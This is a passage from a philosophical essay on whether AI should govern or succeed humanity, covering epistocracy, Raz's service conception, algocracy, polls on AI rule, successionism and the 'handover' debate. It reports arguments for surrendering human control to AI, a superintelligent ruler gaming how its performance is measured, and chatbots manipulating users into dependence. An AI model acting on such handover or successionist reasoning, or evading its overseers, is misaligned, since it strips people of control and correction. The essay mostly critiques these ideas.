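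Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over others, but he argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding it. Caplan discusses this reply in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Defendants are entitled to a jury that pays attention to the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens are entitled to an electorate that does the same. This avoids the fallacy of inferring authority from expertise, but it supports rule by an AI much less than rule by a human elite. A juror who understands the trial isn't disqualified because a more brilliant one is available. And if no human were competent enough to govern, Brennan's principle would remove people from power without establishing who should replace them.

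Estlund thinks some people can have legitimate authority over others. In his view, political expertise could justify such authority only if the claim to expertise were acceptable from every qualified point of view, which roughly means every view that isn't crazy or vicious, including mistaken ones. He doubts that any human group could meet this standard. Educated people may share a bias that nobody has noticed, and a reasonable citizen could refuse to defer to them because of that possibility, even if no such bias exists.

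Caplan answered that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test looks close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan adds in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that objections like Estlund's would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system. This is a serious problem for Estlund because reasonable people disagree about how to count votes and draw districts. Estlund can reply that equal votes at least don't require some citizens to accept that others are their betters.

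An AI system might pass Estlund's test more easily than a human elite. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, supposes that nobody would doubt its intellectual superiority, and notes that it wouldn't live among us as a privileged class. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to a reliably better AI system. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, agrees that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI. Both look for an objection that does. Donahue argues that a people can't build up its own record of moral achievement under any epistocracy. Lechterman suggests that we might feel alienated from laws we had no part in making, though he admits that many people would accept this in return for much less injustice.

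But Lechterman's supposition is easier to grant for mathematics than for morality. A Catholic and an atheist can both check that a machine has proved a theorem, but they have no shared way to check its opinions on abortion, and each will judge the machine by how far it agrees with them. So reasonable people could keep disputing whether the machine was morally wise even if it was.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues, on more practical grounds, that the best chooser may not be the best ruler because the available options can depend on who is choosing. Suppose voters can pick between hospital plans worth 100, 80 and 60, and they settle for 80. An AI ruler would have picked the plan worth 100 from the same list. But if people dodge taxes they had no say in, the best plan available to the AI might be worth only 70, and the country would do better leaving the choice to the less intelligent voters.

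### Raz and the service conception

The strongest case for obeying a wiser machine comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that better judgement can be a basis for authority. He called his theory the service conception, because on this view an authority exists to serve the people under it. It has four main parts:

1. Orders should be based on reasons that people already have. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, and a tax authority works out how much that is. (Raz called this the dependence thesis.)
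2. A person is likely to act on those reasons better by following the orders than by trying to work things out alone. (The normal justification thesis.)
3. When that is so, the order replaces the person's own reasons instead of joining them on the scales. (The pre-emption thesis.)
4. The matter isn't one that people should decide for themselves even if they would do it less well. (The independence condition.)

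Arithmetic shows why Raz wanted pre-emption, even though it sounds servile. Suppose Anna makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions and would get 70 right, while an AI system would get 95 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32 decisions, and the AI will be right on about 28 or 29 of those. If Anna always follows the AI, she gets 95 right. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets about 82 right. A person who takes advice into account and then does what she likes gets only part of the benefit.

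Raz allowed exceptions to obedience for clear mistakes. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that his theory can support only obedience with such exceptions. If people aim to act well, they will probably do better with a habit of obeying that they can break when something looks badly wrong than by setting their own reasons aside. The difference is large for an AI ruler, because people with this habit keep looking for mistakes.

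The service conception supports much of the objector's case, since an AI system wiser than any human would help nearly everyone to act better on nearly every subject. But on Raz's account, authority varies by person and by topic. A machine might have authority over how fast Anna drives in fog but not over which drug she prescribes, if she is the rare doctor who knows more about the drug than the machine does. Raz also thought that governments get much of their authority from coordinating people, which takes more than wisdom. If two equally wise machines gave drivers conflicting instructions, one to keep left and the other to keep right, they couldn't both have authority.

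The independence condition limits AI rule further. The Stanford entry gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man named Alf to better friends than he would choose himself. Most people would say that Alf should still choose his own friends. Setting the safe level of lead in water is probably not like this, but deciding what a country should honour, how it should treat its minorities or whether it should go to war may well be. If governing ourselves is worth doing even when we do it badly, then better judgement would not give an AI the right to make these decisions, which are the most important ones it would make as a ruler.

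Critics also doubt that Raz found the right basis for authority. Stephen Darwall describes a financial adviser whose clients would make more money by following her instructions. She meets Raz's main condition, but she has no standing to demand obedience, and a client who ignores her doesn't wrong her. Raz answered that a duty to obey doesn't have to come with a right to rule. This may answer the objection, but then even the theory most favourable to a wiser machine wouldn't show that the machine deserves to be in charge.

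Thomas Christiano describes a case in which the Nazis ask George, who hates them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he will do the job worse than anyone else they could find. Following their orders lets him slow production more than refusing would, so he acts better on his own reasons by obeying. Raz's main condition then seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd. One proposed fix requires an authority to be trustworthy and to take responsibility for its power over others, so an AI system would have to do more than produce good results.

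### How would people know, and could they withdraw?

Raz thought that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, or at least to form reliable beliefs about it. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises his theory on this point. Legitimacy is even harder to know when the authority is a machine. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (2019) had already compared government use of AI with Raz's conditions, and Rost applies those conditions to a superintelligence with limited legal powers.

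Rost accepts that we can judge an authority that knows somewhat more than we do. Few people understand a central bank's economic models, but anyone can see whether inflation is near the target. This fails with a superintelligence, because its decisions could change society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them. It could also foresee how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. For example, an AI ruler that promised to cut crime might reduce it, or might only change which crimes the police record.

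AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes a simpler version from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to help him choose. He can't learn much from interviews, trial periods or references, because a swindler can do well at all of them.

Rost also argues that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. If a central bank hides its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor or refuse to reappoint her. Suppose three such checks each miss one bad decision in five. If they are independent, all three miss the same decision less than 1% of the time. If all three depend on the overseers' ability to understand the machine, and that ability fails, all three could miss the same decision 20% of the time.

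This may be too gloomy for some subjects. People can check a result without following the thinking behind it, for example by seeing whether a bridge stands or having a computer verify a proof. They could give an AI system authority only where such checks exist, or have several systems watch one another, which Rost says might ease some of the problems. But people can rarely check in advance the decisions they most want wisdom for, such as whether to start a war.

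Withdrawal is harder still. Rost's imagined system has a limited mandate that expires unless humans renew it, and humans can overrule it using abilities they already have. The dictatorship in ancient Rome was similar, an emergency office with a six-month limit. Cincinnatus took it in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't, but a machine may not face that pressure.

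Even if a machine always stepped aside when told to, people would need to be able to manage without it. David Hume argued that citizens who can't afford to leave their country don't consent to its government by staying, any more than a man carried onto a ship against his will consents to the captain's orders by not jumping into the sea. If an AI system ran the power stations, hospitals and food supply, and nobody else remembered how, people might keep a legal right to dismiss it but never dare to use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call them unfree even if the system treated them kindly, because he thinks freedom requires that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with us.

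One compromise is the "limited epistocracy" that Jeffrey defends, in which expert institutions give citizens several workable options to choose from. An AI system could similarly propose three budgets and let people vote on them. People would still make the final decision, but the system would have a lot of control over the outcome because it chose the options.

### Algocracy

The menu problem can arise without a superintelligence. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what the people inside the system can do. He says he doesn't mean a machine seizing power, and humans may still sign every order in such a system.

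Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both and so threatens their legitimacy. His everyday example is an Amazon warehouse. Human stockkeepers group similar items together, but Amazon's "chaotic storage" software assigns each item to wherever there is room and records the location. This wastes less space, but workers can't find anything unless the software directs them. They know what the system is for but can't take part in how it works. Danaher fears that the same will happen in tax, policing and law.

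He doesn't think it is enough to tell citizens that an algorithm picks out likely tax cheats. If the state uses force against people, they should be able to examine and challenge the factors used to select them. He also doubts that people should simply resist these algorithms, because they may catch more tax evasion and may sometimes be fairer than biased officials.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from a commercial program whose workings were secret when sentencing, but required warnings about the program's limits. Rost reads this as a refusal to give an advisory tool authority over the judge. The arrangement depends on judges being able to disagree with the score, and disagreeing gets harder to justify as the score gets more accurate.

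*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes Danaher's diagnosis. It argues that secrecy in human government is bad because of its consequences, such as violations of the public's rights, and that an algorithm doesn't seem to have the same obligations as an official. It concludes that opponents of algorithmic rule need new arguments. The paper has a point about the algorithm, but officials still run the agency that uses it, and they owe the public an explanation whichever tool they used. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that such tools already govern us, and counts many government uses of AI among the highest-stakes cases.

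### Would people accept an AI ruler?

A sizeable minority of people say they might accept government by AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers a series of international surveys on trust in AI. Rasmussen Reports (*Toplines*, 2025) asked young American voters directly about AI government, and YouGov (*AI poll results*, 2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they would trust AI to do.

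| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | about 1,058 people in 70 countries, May 2025 | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives? | 38% agreed |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 US likely voters under 40, 31 October to 2 November 2025 | Take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy? | 41% for, 49% against |
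| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | How much do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University | US poll, March 2026 | If AI were proven better at reading medical scans, whom would you rely on? | 81% AI and a human, 14% a human only, 3% AI only |

The Rasmussen question was leading, because Rasmussen told people that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. Even so, 41% is a lot. In the same poll, 36% would let an AI system determine people's rights, including rights of speech and religion, and 35% would give it command of the world's largest armies.

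Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* reports that 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to. These were separate ratings, so they don't establish the Collective Intelligence Project's best-known finding, that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Some people presumably trusted both, and the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%. The project's own figures for trust in chatbots range from 50% to 58%, and only about 34% of people trusted the companies that make them. In the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

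Older European surveys got higher and lower numbers because they asked different questions. In January 2019 IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven countries, and a quarter preferred that AI rather than politicians make policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later the university asked about replacing at least *some* politicians with AI. Lechterman reports that 51% of Europeans supported this, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons.

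Quinnipiac's respondents came closest to answering the question about authority, because the pollsters told them to assume that the machine was better. Nearly all still wanted a human involved. Some may not have believed the assumption, though, and Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes the result to a lack of trust.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) warn against treating public acceptance of an automated system as if it made the system legitimate. The 41% of young voters who would hand policy to an AI can't consent for the 49% who wouldn't. A fair election might bind both groups, as it does with human governments. But the AI would then hold office because it had won the vote, and voters could choose someone less intelligent next time.

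## Would it be good for AI to replace humanity?

Even if no machine has a right to govern us, a universe full of machines might be better than one full of people. Successionists believe something like this, and some of them would accept our extinction. If they are right, losing the future to AI wouldn't be a catastrophe, and the fifth premise of the AI risk case is false.

### Who wants a successor?

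The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), worried less than most people about machines overtaking us. He called them our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Scott Alexander retells the story in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

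Musk may have softened since. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, though Musk didn't write that humans should disappear.

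The most organised advocate is Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants people to build a "Worthy Successor". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did Sigal Samuel, who described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and said most people in the room disagreed. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that humans needn't survive, because something of the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing.

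Samuel concludes that this isn't a fringe view. But an invitation-only meeting for people interested in a successor can't show how common the view is elsewhere. Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, overheard people say that it would be fine for humans to vanish if something better took our place, but didn't think many people held this view (*Handing over humanity*, 2026).

The label "AI successionism" doesn't cover everyone who wants our species replaced. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complains that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over. They want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers.

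Kulveit suggests that successionism spreads because it relieves discomfort. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could go terribly wrong, yet they keep building it, and almost nobody wants to be the villain. It is also sad to imagine machines making our achievements irrelevant. In the successionist story, the builder is a hero and our replacement is progress. Kulveit expects people to keep assembling these stories from familiar ideas, such as guilt about the environment, opposition to racism and the wish to see one's children do well.

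Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets that question aside, and his account of the belief doesn't help settle it, because comforting beliefs can be true. A commenter objected that someone could write much the same post about AI safety, and Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom. Successionists also give arguments, which need separate answers.

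### Is succession inevitable?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

1. Humanity has no single government and no agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
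4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

He concluded that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us.

Someone who is terrified of AI can accept all four steps, because none of them is about whether the result would be good. Everyone alive today will die, but that is not a reason for doctors to hasten their deaths. Sutton seems to recognise that the four steps don't settle whether the result would be good, since he told Patel that people can choose whether to regard the machines with pride, as their offspring, or with horror.

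The forecast is also less certain than "inevitable" suggests. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the first step doesn't rule out a joint decision to stop. The fourth step depends heavily on what people choose to hand over.

Believing that AI will inevitably take over can also help to bring that about, because if every company expects the others to carry on regardless, none has much reason to stop. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that people need to think about where AI is heading in the long run. The essay gives his own views, not the company's. Its title refers to an assumption in the AI industry that machines will take over the direction of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline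 Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good.

If nobody can prevent some kind of succession, it makes sense to aim for the least bad kind. That means choosing carefully among possible successors rather than accepting whichever one arrives first.

Moravec and Sutton both compare AI systems to children, which offers a reason to accept being replaced and not just a forecast that it will happen. Good parents accept that their children will outlive them and run things differently. But children get the human capacities for affection, boredom and grief without anyone engineering them, and good parents wouldn't accept a child's plan to kill the neighbours as part of becoming independent. Kulveit adds that most people want their actual children to inherit the future, and successionists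 would deny them that.

### Would AI have better lives?

A better argument starts from the welfare of the successors. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended it in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), which goes roughly like this:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We will plausibly be able to design artificial beings with whatever traits we like, including traits that make for much better lives than ours.
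3. The planet's resources would then do more good if they went to those beings.
4. So we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

The harm to us could be small only if nobody had to die early, for example if people stopped having children. Shiller's argument therefore doesn't support a violent takeover.

Robert Nozick had used a similar idea to attack utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible. In 1974 he imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more pleasure out of anything it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. Utilitarians would apparently have to give it everything, including our lives. Most readers conclude that something must be wrong with the theory.

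Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that such creatures might be possible to build. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Its owner could copy it in minutes, and its designers might give it more intense pleasures than humans can feel.

Shulman and Bostrom didn't conclude that AI should replace humanity. They compared giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans the rest. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times everything people have today. A utilitarian would consider this split almost as good as giving digital minds everything, and most humans would be delighted with it.

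This is a serious problem for the argument from better lives. The argument may well give us a reason to create happy digital minds, but replacing humanity would add almost nothing to their total happiness unless resources were very scarce. Shiller's version is about a single planet, where land used to feed people can't be used for computers. If AI can reach other stars, people and digital minds would hardly need to compete for resources.

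The argument also relies on a disputed view of population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to compare worlds with different people in them. Under Shiller's first premise, we should create whichever future generations would have the best lives. But a couple who learned that they could have had a happier child would have no reason to swap the child they already have. Many people think we should make people happy but don't think we should create as many happy people as possible. On their view, the beings who would have replaced us lose nothing if we never create them, but humans already alive could lose a great deal if they were replaced.

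Finally, the successors need to be conscious. If they feel nothing, the planet would contain no well-being after humans are gone. A utilitarian might still take the risk, because a 10% chance that a trillion machines are conscious gives an expected 100 billion conscious beings, more than ten times the present human population. But people could study the machines first and decide later.

### Intelligence and moral worth

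Shiller's argument is about how well a life goes, and intelligence might have little to do with that. In 1789 the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A chess program can beat every human player, but people don't grieve when they close it. Nearly everyone would save a newborn baby from a fire before the most advanced computer in the world, even though the baby can't play any game.

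Someone who says that superior minds deserve the future must also claim that a more intelligent mind has experiences worth more than ours. This is possible, since music means more to an adult who has learned to follow it than to a toddler. But this link between intelligence and richer experience holds among creatures that already feel something, and we have no evidence that skill at planning and proving theorems would produce feeling in a machine that started with none.

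Shapiro (2026) used to believe in succession and now disagrees with it, but he still takes the argument seriously in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He points out that there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. That seems correct, but it is only about ability, and people can be worse than machines at every task and still have lives worth living.

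### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that the same amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it, so ignoring a pig's pain because it is a pig is a prejudice, like ignoring a person's pain because of their race.

If AI systems can suffer, then under Singer's principle we can't dismiss their suffering just because they run on silicon. But the principle doesn't make human interests count for less. Billions of people want to go on living, and a machine that ignored this just because they were made of flesh would also violate the principle. Page had a fair complaint if Musk gave digital minds no weight, but someone can give them weight and still want humanity to survive.

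Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he bets that even Page would want to stop them with a computer virus if we had one. He also thinks it would be very odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks ordinary rights to life, liberty and property settle the question.

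Those rights protect us from being killed or robbed, but they offer less protection against a peaceful decline in which people have fewer and fewer children and machines fill the space. Bernard Williams gave a reason to object to that too. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he argued that things matter to creatures that care about them, and that we favour humans because we care about one another. In his view, critics of speciesism are wrong to suppose that we must think humans matter more to the universe, since the universe has no point of view and nothing matters to it.

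Williams also imagined aliens, but his were wise and well-meaning. They study us carefully and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Some humans might weigh the case impartially and agree. Williams thought the right question to ask those humans was "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and racial conflicts to silence doubters. He is right that loyalty can't excuse whatever a group does, but it can still permit some things. A mother may rescue her own child from a burning house before a more gifted stranger, though she may not set fire to the stranger's house. Similarly, humans could refuse to make way for a superior AI without being entitled to torture it.

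At the symposium, Faggella said people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". Williams would answer that the cosmos doesn't ask questions. Samuel similarly writes in Vox that value is always value to someone. A moral realist can disagree with both. If some futures are better than others regardless of what anyone cares about, a human who sides with humans might be siding with the worse future. Williams's argument explains why we may resist being replaced, but it can't convince a realist that the world would be better if we won.

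### What about the way we treat animals?

Some people reach the successionist's conclusion out of guilt. Humans kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many of us would defend this by saying animals are less intelligent than we are. A superintelligence could say the same about us, so we seem to have no right to complain.

Whether we deserve to be treated by AI as we treat animals depends on whether our treatment of animals is justified. If it isn't, a machine that treated us the same way would also be doing wrong, and the lesson is to treat animals such as chickens better. A burglar whose own house is ransacked may get little sympathy, but ransacking it is still wrong, and it also harms his children, who never stole anything.

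If our treatment of animals *is* justified, our greater intelligence is unlikely to be the reason. An adult pig can do far more than a newborn baby, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to farm babies. Immanuel Kant gave a special status to beings who can reason about how to act, but he treated this ability as a threshold, and everyone above it has the same status. Einstein didn't have stronger rights than his postman, and a machine that could out-think them both wouldn't have weakened the rights of either. Faggella's description of a mind "above man as man is above rodents", which Kulveit quotes, assumes that status keeps rising past that threshold.

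Other meat-eaters say every species is entitled to put itself first. That defence might excuse a machine for preferring machines, but it would equally excuse humans for fighting back.

So the comparison with animals is a problem mainly for people who think that a cow's lower intelligence alone justifies killing it. To be consistent, they would need to find a different objection to an AI takeover or stop eating meat.

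### What would a worthy successor be like?

Alexander once thought that Page and Musk simply had different values, but he found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In one, AI systems resemble clever, likeable people. They live beside us for a while, then leave to settle the galaxy, where they have political squabbles, build monuments to great robots of the past and make art we wouldn't understand. In the other, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and fills the galaxy with paperclips without ever being conscious. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere in between.

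His essay lists what he would want from a successor:

- **Consciousness.** Losing it from the universe might be a total loss. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them.
- **Individuality.** He would be more willing to accept many distinct individuals than a single hive mind. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but it isn't clear which of the two they would become.
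- **Art, philosophy and curiosity.** Any ambitious machine will study physics, because physics is useful. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, and a machine optimised for one goal might have no use for it.
- **No force.** A successor that wants to kill us isn't as superior as it thinks.

He gives reasons for caring about these things, but no theory that ties them together. For instance, it isn't obvious why a happy hive mind would be worth less than a happy crowd. Most views would require consciousness, which is also the hardest condition to check, because a system that has learned from billions of pages of human writing can describe feelings well whether or not it has any.

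Alexander also doubts that merging with AI would let us avoid the choice. People have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could put a sword in someone's arm. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for human-AI hybrids to end before the surgery is possible. His argument counts against the hopes of the people Torres describes, who want to become the successors themselves.

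Kulveit accuses successionists of moving between the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable and the bold claim that the kinds we are likely to get, if nobody intervenes, would be good. Alexander's hopeful story supports only the modest claim, because greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better goals and nobody yet knows how to build a successor to specification. People who want a worthy successor therefore have as much reason as anyone to worry about getting a bad one.

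### Handing over without a fight

A gentler proposal would keep people alive and comfortable but let AI make most of the important decisions. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends it at length in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal guest post for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

According to the post, AI could be more virtuous than human decision-makers because, unlike evolution, developers can aim for virtue. It could also be more intelligent and keep up with events that moved too fast for people. Nearly every past society did terrible things that seemed normal at the time, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that AI advice would be enough to save us from our own errors, since people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up.

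Under the proposal, before AI systems took over most decisions, they would have to show strong evidence that they weren't scheming, do philosophy very well, and have stable preferences that still changed in response to good arguments. They would also need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. Humans could keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

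Much of the case rests on very rough guesses. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world left to ordinary human decisions would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value. If the best world scores 100, the human-run world scores less than 1. A handover with a 2% chance of producing the best world, and otherwise worth nothing, would have an expected score of 2, which is still better than human control. The post doesn't recommend such a reckless gamble, but guesses that could justify it are a weak basis for an irreversible decision. They also depend on the assumption that most of what matters is how we use distant galaxies, and many people care more about what happens here.

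Another argument is that we can't object to AI control just because it would lead to a future that seems alien to us. Values will either stay fixed or drift. Fixing them would be horrifying, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone who came later. If they drift, the future will look alien to us whoever is in charge. But this leaves out who changes the values. Modern Egyptians don't share the pharaohs' values because generations of people argued, converted, rebelled and changed their minds. A person can welcome that kind of change and still object to a machine changing our values for us.

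Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about disenfranchising humans by pointing out that nearly all future minds may be digital. Denying them political power would then disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. But those minds don't exist yet, and people can decide whether to create them. If every digital mind had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could copy a loyal one until the copies could win every election. The post proposes regulation to require virtuous AI, or a rule that leading systems from several companies must agree before anything happens. Requiring agreement would catch a bias that one company had introduced, but would be less useful against errors that all the systems had learned from the same human writing.

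It is also unclear how anyone would confirm that an AI had discovered moral truths. The post suggests making sure that the AI is good at philosophy and then asking it. But as with an AI ruler, people who disagree about morality would have no shared way to check its answers, and they could mistake a very persuasive system for a wise one, which Kulveit warns against. Some versions of ChatGPT-4o persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights, but hardly anyone thinks those systems had made great progress in ethics.

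He would rather improve humanity first. Individuals and institutions could become much wiser than they are, and a wiser humanity might later decide to hand over some control. Unlike extinction, waiting keeps both options open. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control isn't automatically the safer choice, because humans have also kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. That is a fair point about delay in general, but it would justify acting early only if we had more reason to trust the machines than to trust our descendants.

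By late 2026 this had become a public argument between AI companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute the idea of surrendering free will to him. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. OpenAI's Sam Altman also objected, calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

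Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is Teslo's impression and not a survey result. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

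Teslo herself objects that few supporters explain where most people's consent would come from, or what democracy would mean once AI had control. One person building AI at a large company told her that rule by a benevolent machine wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

Mowshowitz agrees that the alternatives to handing control to AI look poor. Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in charge by having AI systems monitor other AI systems, but he accepts that this will fail on the current path and doesn't know a good way to limit the pace of progress. Mowshowitz thinks every plan for keeping control of superintelligent AI is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building it.

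## Is the AI safety movement a cult?

Many people never consider plans like these because they don't trust the people who make them. They have heard that fear of AI is the creed of a doomsday cult. This accusation is a claim about how a group behaves, so evidence can support or undermine it. It doesn't settle whether the warnings are true or whether anyone profits from them.

The answer depends largely on which people the accuser means. A few small, intense groups have formed on the fringe of the movement. The rationalist community is far bigger and has its social centre in Berkeley, California. Most people who worry about AI have probably never met a rationalist.

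### From "the Rapture for nerds" to "apocalypse cult"

The comparison with religion began as a joke about optimists. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity, the imagined moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours, "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will lift the faithful to heaven. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison seriously in an article on "apocalyptic AI". He argued that Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had reproduced the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers stuck in a corrupt world and failing bodies look forward to a perfect world and better bodies.

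Critics later applied the comparison to people who fear superintelligence. Marc Andreessen wrote in a June 2023 essay that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult". David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has used the phrase "doomer cult".

On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. The same day Andreessen wrote on X that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and he added a photo of Charles Manson, who sent followers to commit murder in 1969. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* describes the exchange and reports that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, had called himself an "AI safetyist" on a podcast in January and named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an influence.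 In an anti-AI chat group, he had also mused about violence against technology executives.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges, Courthouse News reports. In June, police were searching for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

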